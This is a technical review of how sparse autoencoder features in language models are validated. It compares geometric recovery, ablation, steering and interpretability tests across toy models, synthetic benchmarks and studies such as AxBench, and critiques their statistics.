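Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a single-author preprint from July, built a toy model that squeezes 32 inputs into 8 dimensions and tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each input is zero 95% of the time and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction for input i, so the true features are known exactly. Training gave some inputs more weight than others. The model dropped the 10 inputs with the least weight and represented the other 22 well.

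Bal then trained top-k SAEs with 128 features on h. A good one used 4 features at a time, and a deliberately degraded one used 13. For each of the 22 true features, Bal found the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity in absolute value, and counted 0.90 or more as a recovery. The ablation test presented one true feature alone, switched off the matched SAE feature, and measured

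specificity = drop in the intended output / average change in the other outputs

The steering test did the reverse, forcing the SAE feature on while the true feature was absent. Bal calls a match causally inert if the SAE feature is never active when the true feature is present, which means that ablating the SAE feature has no effect.

In the first audit, 17 of the 22 matches (77%) in the degraded SAE were inert, compared with 2 of 22 in the good one. The abstract gives the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 cosine threshold, but the body of the paper contradicts this. The 17 include matches at any cosine, and Bal identifies only one, at 0.92, as passing the threshold. SAEs with the degraded settings recovered only about 11% of the 22 features.

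A later re-audit retrained both SAEs with settings that make the results exactly repeatable.

| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered but inert | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median steering specificity | 37.7 | 16.9 |

On a Windows build of the same software, the degraded SAE had 19 recoveries, of which 4 were inert. That is about a fifth, compared with three-quarters before, and it comes from a single training run. Bal attributes the change to the new pipeline reaching different weights. But the recovery rate rose to 82% from an earlier average of 11% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large rise, so the earlier 77% inert share is weak evidence.

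The re-audit also measured the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of ablation specificity, among matches where the SAE feature was active. It was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one. In this small sample, cosine similarity was a worse guide to causal effect in the degraded SAE, which most needed checking.

### Opposite pairs

The inert matches in the good SAE had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 in absolute value. A small example shows how such a close match can do nothing under ablation. Suppose true feature A points along (1, 0) and true feature B along (−1, 0). The model can store both on one axis because they rarely occur together. Suppose also that an SAE feature has (1, 0) as both its encoder row and its decoder direction, so that its activity is

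f = max(0, h·(1, 0))

If A is present at strength 0.8, h is (0.8, 0) and f is 0.8, so ablating the SAE feature removes A completely. If B is present at strength 0.6, h is (−0.6, 0) and f is 0, so ablation changes nothing, even though the cosine between B and the decoder direction is −1, a perfect match in absolute value.

Steering still works if the researcher uses the right sign. The model computes the output for B as max(0, h·(−1, 0)). If h starts at (0, 0), adding −0.6 times the decoder direction moves it to (−0.6, 0) and raises the output for B to 0.6. Adding +0.6 times the direction leaves that output at zero. Bal's first steering code always pushed in the positive direction, so in a test case it measured an effect of exactly zero.

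In the good SAE, true features 1 and 8 point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.9998) and are matched to the same SAE feature. That SAE feature was active on every sample of feature 1 and on none of feature 8. Ablating it had a specificity of 535 for feature 1 and zero for feature 8, but steering it with a negative sign raised feature 8 with a specificity of 310. Features 0 and 5 showed the same pattern. Five opposite pairs across the two SAEs account for every inert match in the main re-audit. The extra inert match on Windows occurred because its SAE feature narrowly missed being among the 13 most active.

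Bal concludes that the SAE learned one feature for each shared axis and that better training would not remove the problem. The reconstruction errors suggest a different explanation. A true feature is present in 5% of inputs, with a mean square of one third, so leaving it out of the reconstruction would add about 0.017 to the average squared error if its direction has a length near one. In the earlier runs, SAEs with these settings had average errors of only 0.011 and 0.0003, so they must have represented the supposedly missing features, perhaps with a second SAE feature that points the right way but has a slightly lower cosine. A matching rule based on absolute values would miss that feature. A search restricted to positive cosines would settle the question, but the paper does not report one.

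The same mistake is easy to make with a mean difference, because the vector for negative reviews is the vector for positive reviews with its sign reversed. A researcher who ignores the sign could match the negative vector to an SAE feature for praise. Subtracting that feature's direction might make reviews more negative, while ablating the feature on negative reviews would do nothing. Steering and ablation would seem to disagree, although both results were correct.

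### The check on GPT-2 Small

Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 Small, using 83 handwritten concepts such as beekeeping and astronomy. Because the true directions are unknown in this model, Bal estimated each concept's direction as the mean difference between 8 positive and 8 negative prompts, and lowered the matching threshold to a cosine of 0.5. Only seven concepts met the threshold, and one of the seven matches was inert. This is a rate of 14%, but with so few matches the 95% interval runs from below 1% to 58%. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, so ablating a typical matched feature affected the concept's own words only slightly more than words for other concepts.

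This check has no known answer. A mean difference from 16 prompts is noisy, and an inert match could mean the direction was wrong. One SAE feature was the best match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal suggests the dictionary may have too few separate directions. The mean differences may also share a component unrelated to the concepts, a possibility Bal leaves open. Prompts built from a common template produced more of these collisions, which fits the second explanation better.

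### Supervised dictionaries

Makelov, Lange and Nanda's earlier paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), used a real model, GPT-2 Small, on a task whose circuit other researchers had already worked out. The model can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The circuit detects which name occurs twice and where, then copies the other name. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the two names first appear.

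They gave every value of every attribute its own vector, so that an activation is approximately

a ≈ ā + u(repeated = John) + u(other = Mary) + u(order)

where ā is the average activation. *SAGE* (2024) sets out one recipe for finding these vectors: subtract ā from each activation, then use least squares to fit the vectors to what is left. The dictionary is supervised because researchers supply the labels.

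Makelov and colleagues first tested whether the rebuilt activation â was sufficient for the task. To test whether it was necessary, they replaced a with

mean(â) + (a − â)

which keeps only the part that the dictionary missed, and compared the damage with that of mean ablation. They also tried to change one attribute, such as the name Mary, by removing and adding a few features. The benchmark for success was the effect of substituting the real activation from a prompt with the new name. In a final test, they checked whether the features could be interpreted in terms of the attributes.

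The supervised dictionaries did well on all of these tests. SAEs also found interpretable features, but controlled the model less well, even when Makelov and colleagues trained them only on prompts from this task. The supervised dictionaries give a sparse linear description of the same activations, so the lack of one can't explain the SAEs' failure. The SAEs tended to miss an attribute if another had a slightly larger effect on the activation, and they split two-valued attributes into many features with no clear meaning.

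The labels are still a human choice, and an SAE might divide the task differently but just as well. Makelov and colleagues allowed for this in the editing test by searching for the best features to change on each prompt, whatever the features meant.

### Synthetic benchmarks

Newer benchmarks use far more features than Bal's toy model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others can occur only when a more general "parent" feature is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 features, fewer than the true number, because they assume that SAEs trained on language models also have fewer features than the model.

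The best SAEs detected true features with an F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but were poor at recovering features. They choose features one at a time, much like the gradient pursuit method for rebuilding steering vectors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the true features worse. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps between directions, which is a reason to distrust low error in the steering vector reconstruction test too.

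In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were far more common than others, three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and almost none of the rare ones.

Benchmark design probably explains much of the difference. When m other features are active in d dimensions, their cross-talk on one feature is about √(m/d) times a typical feature's strength. This ratio is 0.44 with about 20 active features in 100 dimensions, and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench, which has about 34 active features in 768 dimensions. Nobody knows the ratio for a large language model.

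Known features can also be used to check the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) included a perfect dictionary among the SAEs it scored. One standard test trains a probe on data where two attributes always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then ablates the SAE features for the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. On this test, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect dictionary.

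An ablation result can also depend on how many features researchers remove, even when the rest of the test stays the same. With 10 features ablated, scores on this test had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. With 500, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, a language model could predict the activity of these SAEs' features from their labels about as well as it could for SAEs on trained models. The difference between random and trained models was larger in the smallest models. Reconstruction scores were also often similar.

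A random network can still preserve differences between its input tokens. Features in random models were mostly active on one or a few tokens, whereas features in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. Because "incredible" and "horrible" are different tokens in the template film reviews, a mean difference, a probe and an SAE could agree on a "sentiment" direction in a network that has learned nothing about sentiment. Steering and ablation should expose this, because the random network has no film-reviewing behaviour to change. Heap and colleagues did not run those tests.

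Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing uses the single best feature for each concept. The editing test replaces the values of chosen features to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

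| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones. They compare the trained SAE with whichever restricted version did best on each test. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The editing score also averages how well an edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is only slightly higher.

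The third version matches the trained SAE on editing, but its directions are less random than they sound. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular part of length 0.6. Training can point that part at a real feature, which gives the vector a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. The best match among 73,728 random directions in this model would be only about 0.10. These SAEs could therefore learn a lot about the model while staying "near" their random start. The result still shows that good editing scores don't require accurate feature directions.

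Chanin used harsher controls on a published SAE for the same layer. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the features. The other replaced all the weights with random ones and kept only the average number of active features.

| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Predicting activity from labels | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
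| Removing a probe's bias by ablation | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Editing facts | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Probing and labelling use only the encoder, so they can't detect the shuffled decoder. The tests that intervene on the activations do detect it.

These controls also show what the agreement tests can miss. Shuffling changes which feature has each direction but leaves the set of directions the same, so a steering vector's highest cosine would not change and gradient pursuit would rebuild the vector equally well. A shuffled SAE therefore passes the geometric part of both tests, and fails only when researchers check whether the matched feature is active on the right texts or ablate its activity. A random dictionary would usually fail the cosine test but could pass the reconstruction test if researchers allowed enough features.

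### How far do toy results carry over?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that synthetic tests set a minimum standard. SAEs assume that features are linear directions, so if SAEs fail on data built to satisfy that assumption, they are unlikely to work on a real model. Their benchmark also reproduces several patterns known from language models, such as SAEs performing worse than supervised probes.

The minimum-standard argument works only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other respects, such as cross-talk. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set the number of features, their correlations or their overlap realistically. Success on toy data may not transfer to real activations. In Korznikov and colleagues' simplest synthetic setting, where all features were equally common, top-k SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. But on Gemma's activations, restricted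 versions of the same type of SAE were competitive with the fully trained one.

In a large model, it is also unclear what a correct answer would be. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only about 30% of their features. At most one of these SAEs' feature lists could be the complete list of true features, and probably none is.

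Toy models are therefore more useful for finding out how a test can fail than for estimating how often it fails. Bal's 9% and 17% are specific to two small SAEs. But the opposite-pair problem could occur with an SAE of any size, because it requires only features that can't have negative activity and a matching rule that ignores signs. Researchers can easily check for it by encoding texts that contain the concept and seeing whether the matched feature is ever active.

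## Do SAEs that score well on one test score well on the others?

The tests so far mostly cover one concept or feature at a time. Researchers also compare whole SAEs, and someone who needs an SAE for steering might choose the one whose features are easiest to label. This only makes sense if SAEs with easily labeled features also tend to be good for steering.

### Kendall's rank coefficient

One way to check is to rank the SAEs by each test and compare the rankings. Kendall's rank coefficient, τ, does this one pair of SAEs at a time. A pair is concordant if the SAE with the higher score on the first test also has the higher score on the second, and discordant if it has the lower one. Without ties,

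τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Here are four invented SAEs:

| SAE | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The four SAEs form six pairs. A and B are each more interpretable than C but steer worse. Both tests rank the other four pairs in the same order, so τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The Spearman correlation, used in the layer tests, would be 0.40 for the same four SAEs, so the two coefficients are not directly comparable.

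Four SAEs are too few to conclude anything, because random steering ranks would give a τ of at least 0.33 in 9 of the 24 possible orders, or 38% of the time.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

The correlation of about 0.30 mentioned earlier comes from *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, an ICLR 2026 paper. The researchers trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on the residual stream at one middle layer.

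The architectures differ in how they keep most features off. ReLU SAEs use a penalty, and TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features on for each token. BatchTopK SAEs fix only the average number over a batch of tokens. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, and Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is on separately from how active it is. About 50 features were active per token at the sparsest setting and about 820 at the densest.

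The interpretability score comes from SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs. A language model reads 15 passages in which a feature's active tokens are marked and writes a label for the feature. It then uses the label to predict which of 14 new passages activate the feature. SAEBench picks four passages where the feature is active and draws the other ten at random. The score is the share of correct predictions. If the feature is inactive in all ten random passages, predicting that none of the 14 activate it would score 10/14, or 0.71.

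Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, devised the steering score. The model follows ordinary instructions while researchers add a feature's decoder direction to its activations. A language model then rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the feature's label (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads fluently (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

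If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a well-written response that leaves out the concept scores 0. A response with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. The 90-SAE study used five instructions to choose the steering strength for each feature and another five to score the feature. Each SAE's interpretability and steering scores were averages over the same 100 features.

Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table gives τ for each subset of the SAEs. Its last column repeats the comparison after the feature selection described below.

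| SAEs | Number | τ, all features | τ, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | −0.19 |
| Gated | 18 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| JumpReLU | 18 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| ReLU | 18 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| About 50 active features | 15 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| About 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| About 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| About 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
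| About 520 | 15 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| About 820 | 15 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 30 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Among SAEs of equal sparsity, the average τ is only 0.17, and its 95% interval includes zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore come from sparser SAEs doing better on both tests. The link seems stronger among the sparsest SAEs. Of the six sparsity levels, only the sparsest has a τ above about 0.37. With 15 SAEs, chance alone would produce a value further from zero than that 5% of the time. The groups also vary more than one design choice at a time, contrary to the paper's description. Each group of 18, for example, mixes three models with six levels of sparsity.

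The interpretability test may favour sparse SAEs. With 820 of 16,384 features active per token, the average feature is active on 5% of tokens. If those tokens were scattered at random, 66% of 21-token passages, the length SAEBench uses, would contain at least one of them. With 50 active features per token, 6% would. A language model that assumes a random passage is unrelated to the feature will therefore be wrong more often for a dense SAE, even if the label accurately describes what activates the feature strongly.

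SAEs that reconstructed activations better tended to do worse on both tests. The share of variance explained had a τ of −0.41 with interpretability and −0.20 with steering. The researchers conclude that training an SAE to reconstruct activations does not make it better for steering. Sparsity could also explain these figures, because an SAE that can use more features per token reconstructs more easily. Either way, low reconstruction error is a poor reason to expect an SAE's features to steer well.

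The true correlation between interpretability and steering could be weaker or stronger than the measured 0.298. The steering judge looks for the same label that was written for the interpretability test, so a bad label can lower both scores and raise the correlation. Noise in the scores lowers the correlation. If the steering scores of individual features have a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, an average over 100 features has a standard error of 0.03, which is large when the averages for different architectures only range from 0.11 to 0.19.

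### Choosing features by token confidence

The researchers suspected that features with no steering effect were hiding a stronger relationship, so they looked for a quick way to find the effective ones. They amplified one feature at a time after the words "From my experience," and measured how the model's prediction for the next token changed. Their measure is

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens. They call it token confidence, although a higher value means that the model is less confident. They used k = 1, so only the probability of the top token matters. If amplifying a feature raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, C falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. If the probability drops to 0.05 instead, C rises by 1.39. A large change in either direction marks a feature as promising, whatever its label.

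For each SAE, the researchers formed several sets from the features with the largest changes. Some sets contained the top one to five features in one direction, and others contained a top percentage. They computed the steering score of each set and kept the best. The average score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B.

Keeping the best set would raise the score even if token confidence were useless. Suppose again that features' scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and an average of 0.15. The average score of five random features then has a standard deviation of 0.13, and the best of ten such sets would score about 0.36 by luck. The sets in the study overlapped, which reduces this effect, but some contained a single feature, which increases it. A fair control would keep the best of the same number of random sets.

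After selection, τ between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. The paper concludes that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. But it recomputed only the steering score for the selected features and still averaged the interpretability score over all 100, so the comparison doesn't show whether the selected features were interpretable. Averaging over fewer features also makes the steering score noisier, which would weaken any correlation.

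The negative values in the last column of the table could all be due to chance. An earlier version of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared interpretability with the gain from selection instead of the final score. Interpretable SAEs tended to have higher scores before selection, so subtracting those scores to get the gain biases the correlation downwards.

An appendix has better evidence about individual features. Compared with using all 100 features, steering with only the 10% most interpretable lowered the average steering score by 35% in Gemma-2-2B and 19% in Gemma-2-9B, and raised it by 10% in Qwen-2.5-3B. A good interpretability score is therefore little help in picking a feature for steering. One feature for the symbol "pi" in mathematics had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0. Another scored 0.57 for interpretability and 1.32 for steering,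 but the high steering score is not very impressive because almost any text would fit the feature's label, "words related to actions or processes in various contexts".

### The dispute over steering with SAEs

Researchers had begun comparing interpretability methods by their steering effects before AxBench. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, treated SAEs, probes and two "lens" methods as variations on one procedure:

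z = σ(xD), then change z_i, then x′ = z′D⁻¹

The matrix D turns an activation x into interpretable values z, and D⁻¹ turns the edited values back into an activation. For an SAE, D is the encoder and D⁻¹ is the decoder. The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix as D, so each value in z is the score of one output token. An approximate inverse turns the scores back into an activation. The tuned lens adds a learned linear map to the logit lens. For probes, the edit adds a multiple of the probe's weights to x.

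Bhalla and colleagues measured how often an edit made the intended feature appear in the text and how much coherence the text lost. They compared methods using edits that moved the activations equally far, on 210 open-ended prompts and four models. The lenses did better than SAEs and probes on simple, concrete features, but prompting kept the text more coherent than any of the editing methods did. The researchers attributed the SAEs' weaker results partly to faulty labels. The lenses also have an advantage on this test because their features are, by definition, output words.

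In January 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, which covers more methods and concepts. They used the labels of Gemma Scope features as concepts, with 500 for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote examples for training and testing. AxBench measures how well each method detects a concept in text and steers the model towards it. The table gives average scores over the four layers. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1 is a direction that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks.

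| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Probes detected concepts nearly as well as the best method but steered worse than SAE features. Across the eight methods that work with directions in the model's activations, including three not shown here, τ between detection and steering was only 0.21. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive, but acknowledged that this was partly due to the labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas.

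Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that AxBench had used many features that were never going to steer. They distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which promote particular words in the text it writes. For each feature, they apply the logit lens to the decoder direction to find the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens on which the feature is most active that are among those 20. For the output score, they compute

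P = (1 − r/V) p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens after a neutral prompt, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P when they strongly amplify the feature.

In samples of 100 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third. Both were low in the middle layers, but they depend on the logit lens, which often works poorly before the late layers. One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in a late layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with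 it produced coherent sentences about hair.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test in Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Test | Layer | SAE, no filter | SAE, filtered | Mean difference | ReFT-r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 20 | 0.191 | not tested | 0.322 | 0.630 |
| | 31 | 0.140 | not tested | 0.158 | 0.401 |
| Arad and colleagues | 20 | 0.293 | 0.546 | not tested | not tested |
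| | 31 | 0.387 | 0.470 | not tested | not tested |

They report a nearly threefold improvement and the best result of any representation-based method at layer 31. But even without the filter, their SAEs scored higher than those of Wu and colleagues. In their own test, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions.

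Arad and colleagues also averaged each rating over five responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages the results. Suppose one response gets 0 for following the instruction, another gets 0 for expressing the concept, and every other rating is 2. Each response scores 0, so the AxBench average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it, so the figures from Arad and colleagues are not comparable with the ReFT-r1 figures from AxBench.

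The filter also removes concepts, so the filtered SAE was tested only on those whose features passed, while ReFT-r1 was tested on all 500 at each layer. Filtering is reasonable if the goal is to learn which features are useful, but less so if the goal is to steer towards a particular concept.

In the 90-SAE study, steering scores were 41%, 37% and 13% higher with token confidence than with the output score in the three models, or about 30% on average. The study reports a 52.52% improvement, but that figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection.

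In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* addressed the problem of labels using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball" to their questions. The researchers counted how often each SAE feature was active in each post and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and chose the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these features at layers 17 and 32.

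For several forums, steering scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, but still below prompting. The LoRA scores came from different concepts and layers, though, and prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that the labels were easier targets. The researchers respond that SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating when both methods used the same labels. This comparison is fairer and suggests that labelling explains much of the poor result in AxBench. The paper's title still implies a stronger result than parity with one baseline.

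*Steering LLMs?* also found that very sparse SAEs, with about ten active features per token, steered about as well as denser ones. The researchers contrast this with the 90-SAE study, where interpretability and steering were most closely related in sparse SAEs. The two findings can both be true, because the first is about how well selected features steer on average and the second is about whether more interpretable SAEs steer better.

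### Is it circular to select features by their steering effect?

Selection is most clearly circular when an experiment uses the same scores to choose features and to report the final result, as the token-confidence experiment does for its best sets. Choosing the steering strength on one half of the instructions and testing on the other half does not fix this if the test half was also used to choose the features.

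Arad and colleagues' filter is less circular. It uses a neutral prompt and token probabilities, while the final test uses instructions and a judge. Both add the same decoder direction, so some agreement follows from the design. But the filter never uses the feature's label, which comes from texts that activate the feature. If a feature that passes the filter then steers the model towards its label, this is new evidence that the label fits.

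The most informative result comes from *Steering LLMs?*, where removing the output score from feature selection made only a modest difference in the steering test. Without that score, the researchers chose features only by their activity on tagged posts, so steering could easily have failed. They had tuned other parts of the procedure for good concept ratings, but only at layer 32, so layer 17 was a fairer test.

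In AxBench, by contrast, choosing features by how well they detected a concept did not improve steering. The results probably differ because AxBench fixed the concept and looked for the best feature, while the newer method chose from thousands of features and many tags, keeping only the pairs that matched well. It therefore avoided concepts that the SAE represents poorly.

Some later tests can still provide new evidence about features selected by their steering effect. A good steering score does not guarantee that a feature is active on new texts about the concept or that ablating it weakens the behaviour, so both are worth testing. A second steering test on similar prompts would provide much less new evidence.

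### Do separate features have separate effects?

Tests can also disagree about discriminant validity, which is whether two features represent separate concepts. Researchers often judge this by when the features are active. Two features seem separate if one responds to sentiment but not formality and the other does the reverse. In December 2025, *From Isolation to Entanglement* compared such correlational measures with steering and found that steering with a feature that tracks one concept can still change others, so these measures do not ensure independent effects.

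Suppose a sentiment feature's activity is uncorrelated with formality in a set of reviews, but steering with its decoder direction makes 30% more of the responses positive and 20% more of them formal. Both results can be right, because the correlation depends on the encoder, while the effect of steering depends on the decoder direction and how later layers process it. Chanin's SAE with shuffled decoder directions is an extreme case, since correlational measures of separateness would not detect the shuffling, but steering would push the model in the wrong direction.

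To test whether the effects are separate, researchers need to steer with each feature and measure every concept, not just the intended one. The AxBench score does not cover unintended concepts, so a response that was positive, relevant and fluent would get full marks even if it had also become more formal.

### What does a weak correlation imply about one feature?

A τ of 0.3 between SAEs' average scores doesn't make a well-tested feature less trustworthy. An SAE with an average steering score of 0.15 could have 90 features that score 0 and 10 that score 1.5. If someone has steered with one of those 10 on new prompts, found it active on the right texts and seen the behaviour weaken after ablation, they have direct evidence about that feature, and the scores of the other 90 hardly affect it.

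Because the correlation is weak, researchers can't skip a test just because a feature, or its SAE, did well on another one. If a label predicts a feature's activity well, that gives little reason to expect that steering with the feature will succeed. Steering can also have a strong effect when the feature's label is vague or misleading.

Passing both tests is more informative if the tests are nearly unrelated than if the same features always pass both, perhaps because the tests share a flaw. But noisy scores also produce a weak correlation, and they can hide a shared flaw. To find out whether noise explains the weak correlation, researchers would have to repeat each test with new prompts and check whether the same features pass again.

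An SAE can also contain useful features when τ is zero. Suppose 20% of 1,000 features pass a labelling test, 10% pass a steering test, and the results are unrelated. About 20 features will still pass both, and those that pass again on new data are worth using.

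## What does disagreement show, and how can its cause be found?

When methods disagree, at least one assumption behind the tests is false, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. Researchers should first check that the results really conflict. If steering raises a behaviour by 12 points and ablation lowers it by 6, each with a margin of error of 10 points, the two effects may be equally large. The tests should also use the same direction, layer and texts, because a difference in any of these can cause a disagreement by itself.

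| Pattern of results | Possible causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works but ablation does nothing | The model has another copy of the information; later components compensate (self-repair); steering pushes the activations off-distribution | Steer with changes no larger than natural ones; ablate the likely copies together |
| Ablation works but steering does nothing | The feature's effect depends on the context; it works only alongside other features; the ablation did general damage | Measure the effect separately in each context; ablate matched features and test an unrelated task |
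| Steering works but no SAE feature aligns with the vector | The SAE lacks the concept or spreads it over many features; the vector mostly contains something else; the decomposition excluded negative coefficients | Encode the prompts separately, rebuild the vector, and steer with the rebuilt part and with the remainder |
| A feature is active but changing it has no effect | The model doesn't use it for this behaviour; it tracks a word or symbol that accompanies the concept | Vary the word and the concept independently; test other behaviours |
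| Adding and removing a feature shift the behaviour the same way | Both changes disrupt the model; the effect reverses at high strength; the behaviour is already near its maximum or minimum | Try small strengths in both directions; compare random features; measure coherence |
| The methods favour different layers | The curves are flat or noisy; the information moves to other tokens; the direction changes with depth | Resample the data; recompute the direction at each layer; ablate at other tokens |

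The table assumes that the feature is active on texts about the concept, which researchers should check first.

### Steering works but ablation does nothing

Redundancy can cause this pattern, and the three substitutable features in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* look like an example. Their labels are philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. When the researchers multiplied each feature's direction by 500 and subtracted all three from Qwen3-1.7B's activations, an automatic check found placeholders such as "Vc. 100+" in 7 of 72 responses.

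The study tested two simpler explanations. The first was that subtracting any three active features might have this effect. Subtracting five other sets of three produced no placeholders in 360 responses. Depending on the set, 8% to 54% of responses were broken in other ways, such as repeating a word, compared with 4% for the original three. The second was that a large enough change to the activations in any direction might have this effect, but random directions that distorted the activations about as much produced placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 responses. This kind of damage therefore seems specific to the three features, though seven responses to three prompts are not much evidence.

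The experiments don't fully support the study's claim that the features are jointly necessary, because they used negative steering, not ablation. The researchers chose features that were more active on introspective questions than on tasks such as recipes. If the features are mostly off in recipes, ablating them would have changed little there, and the damage probably came from steering the activations off-distribution.

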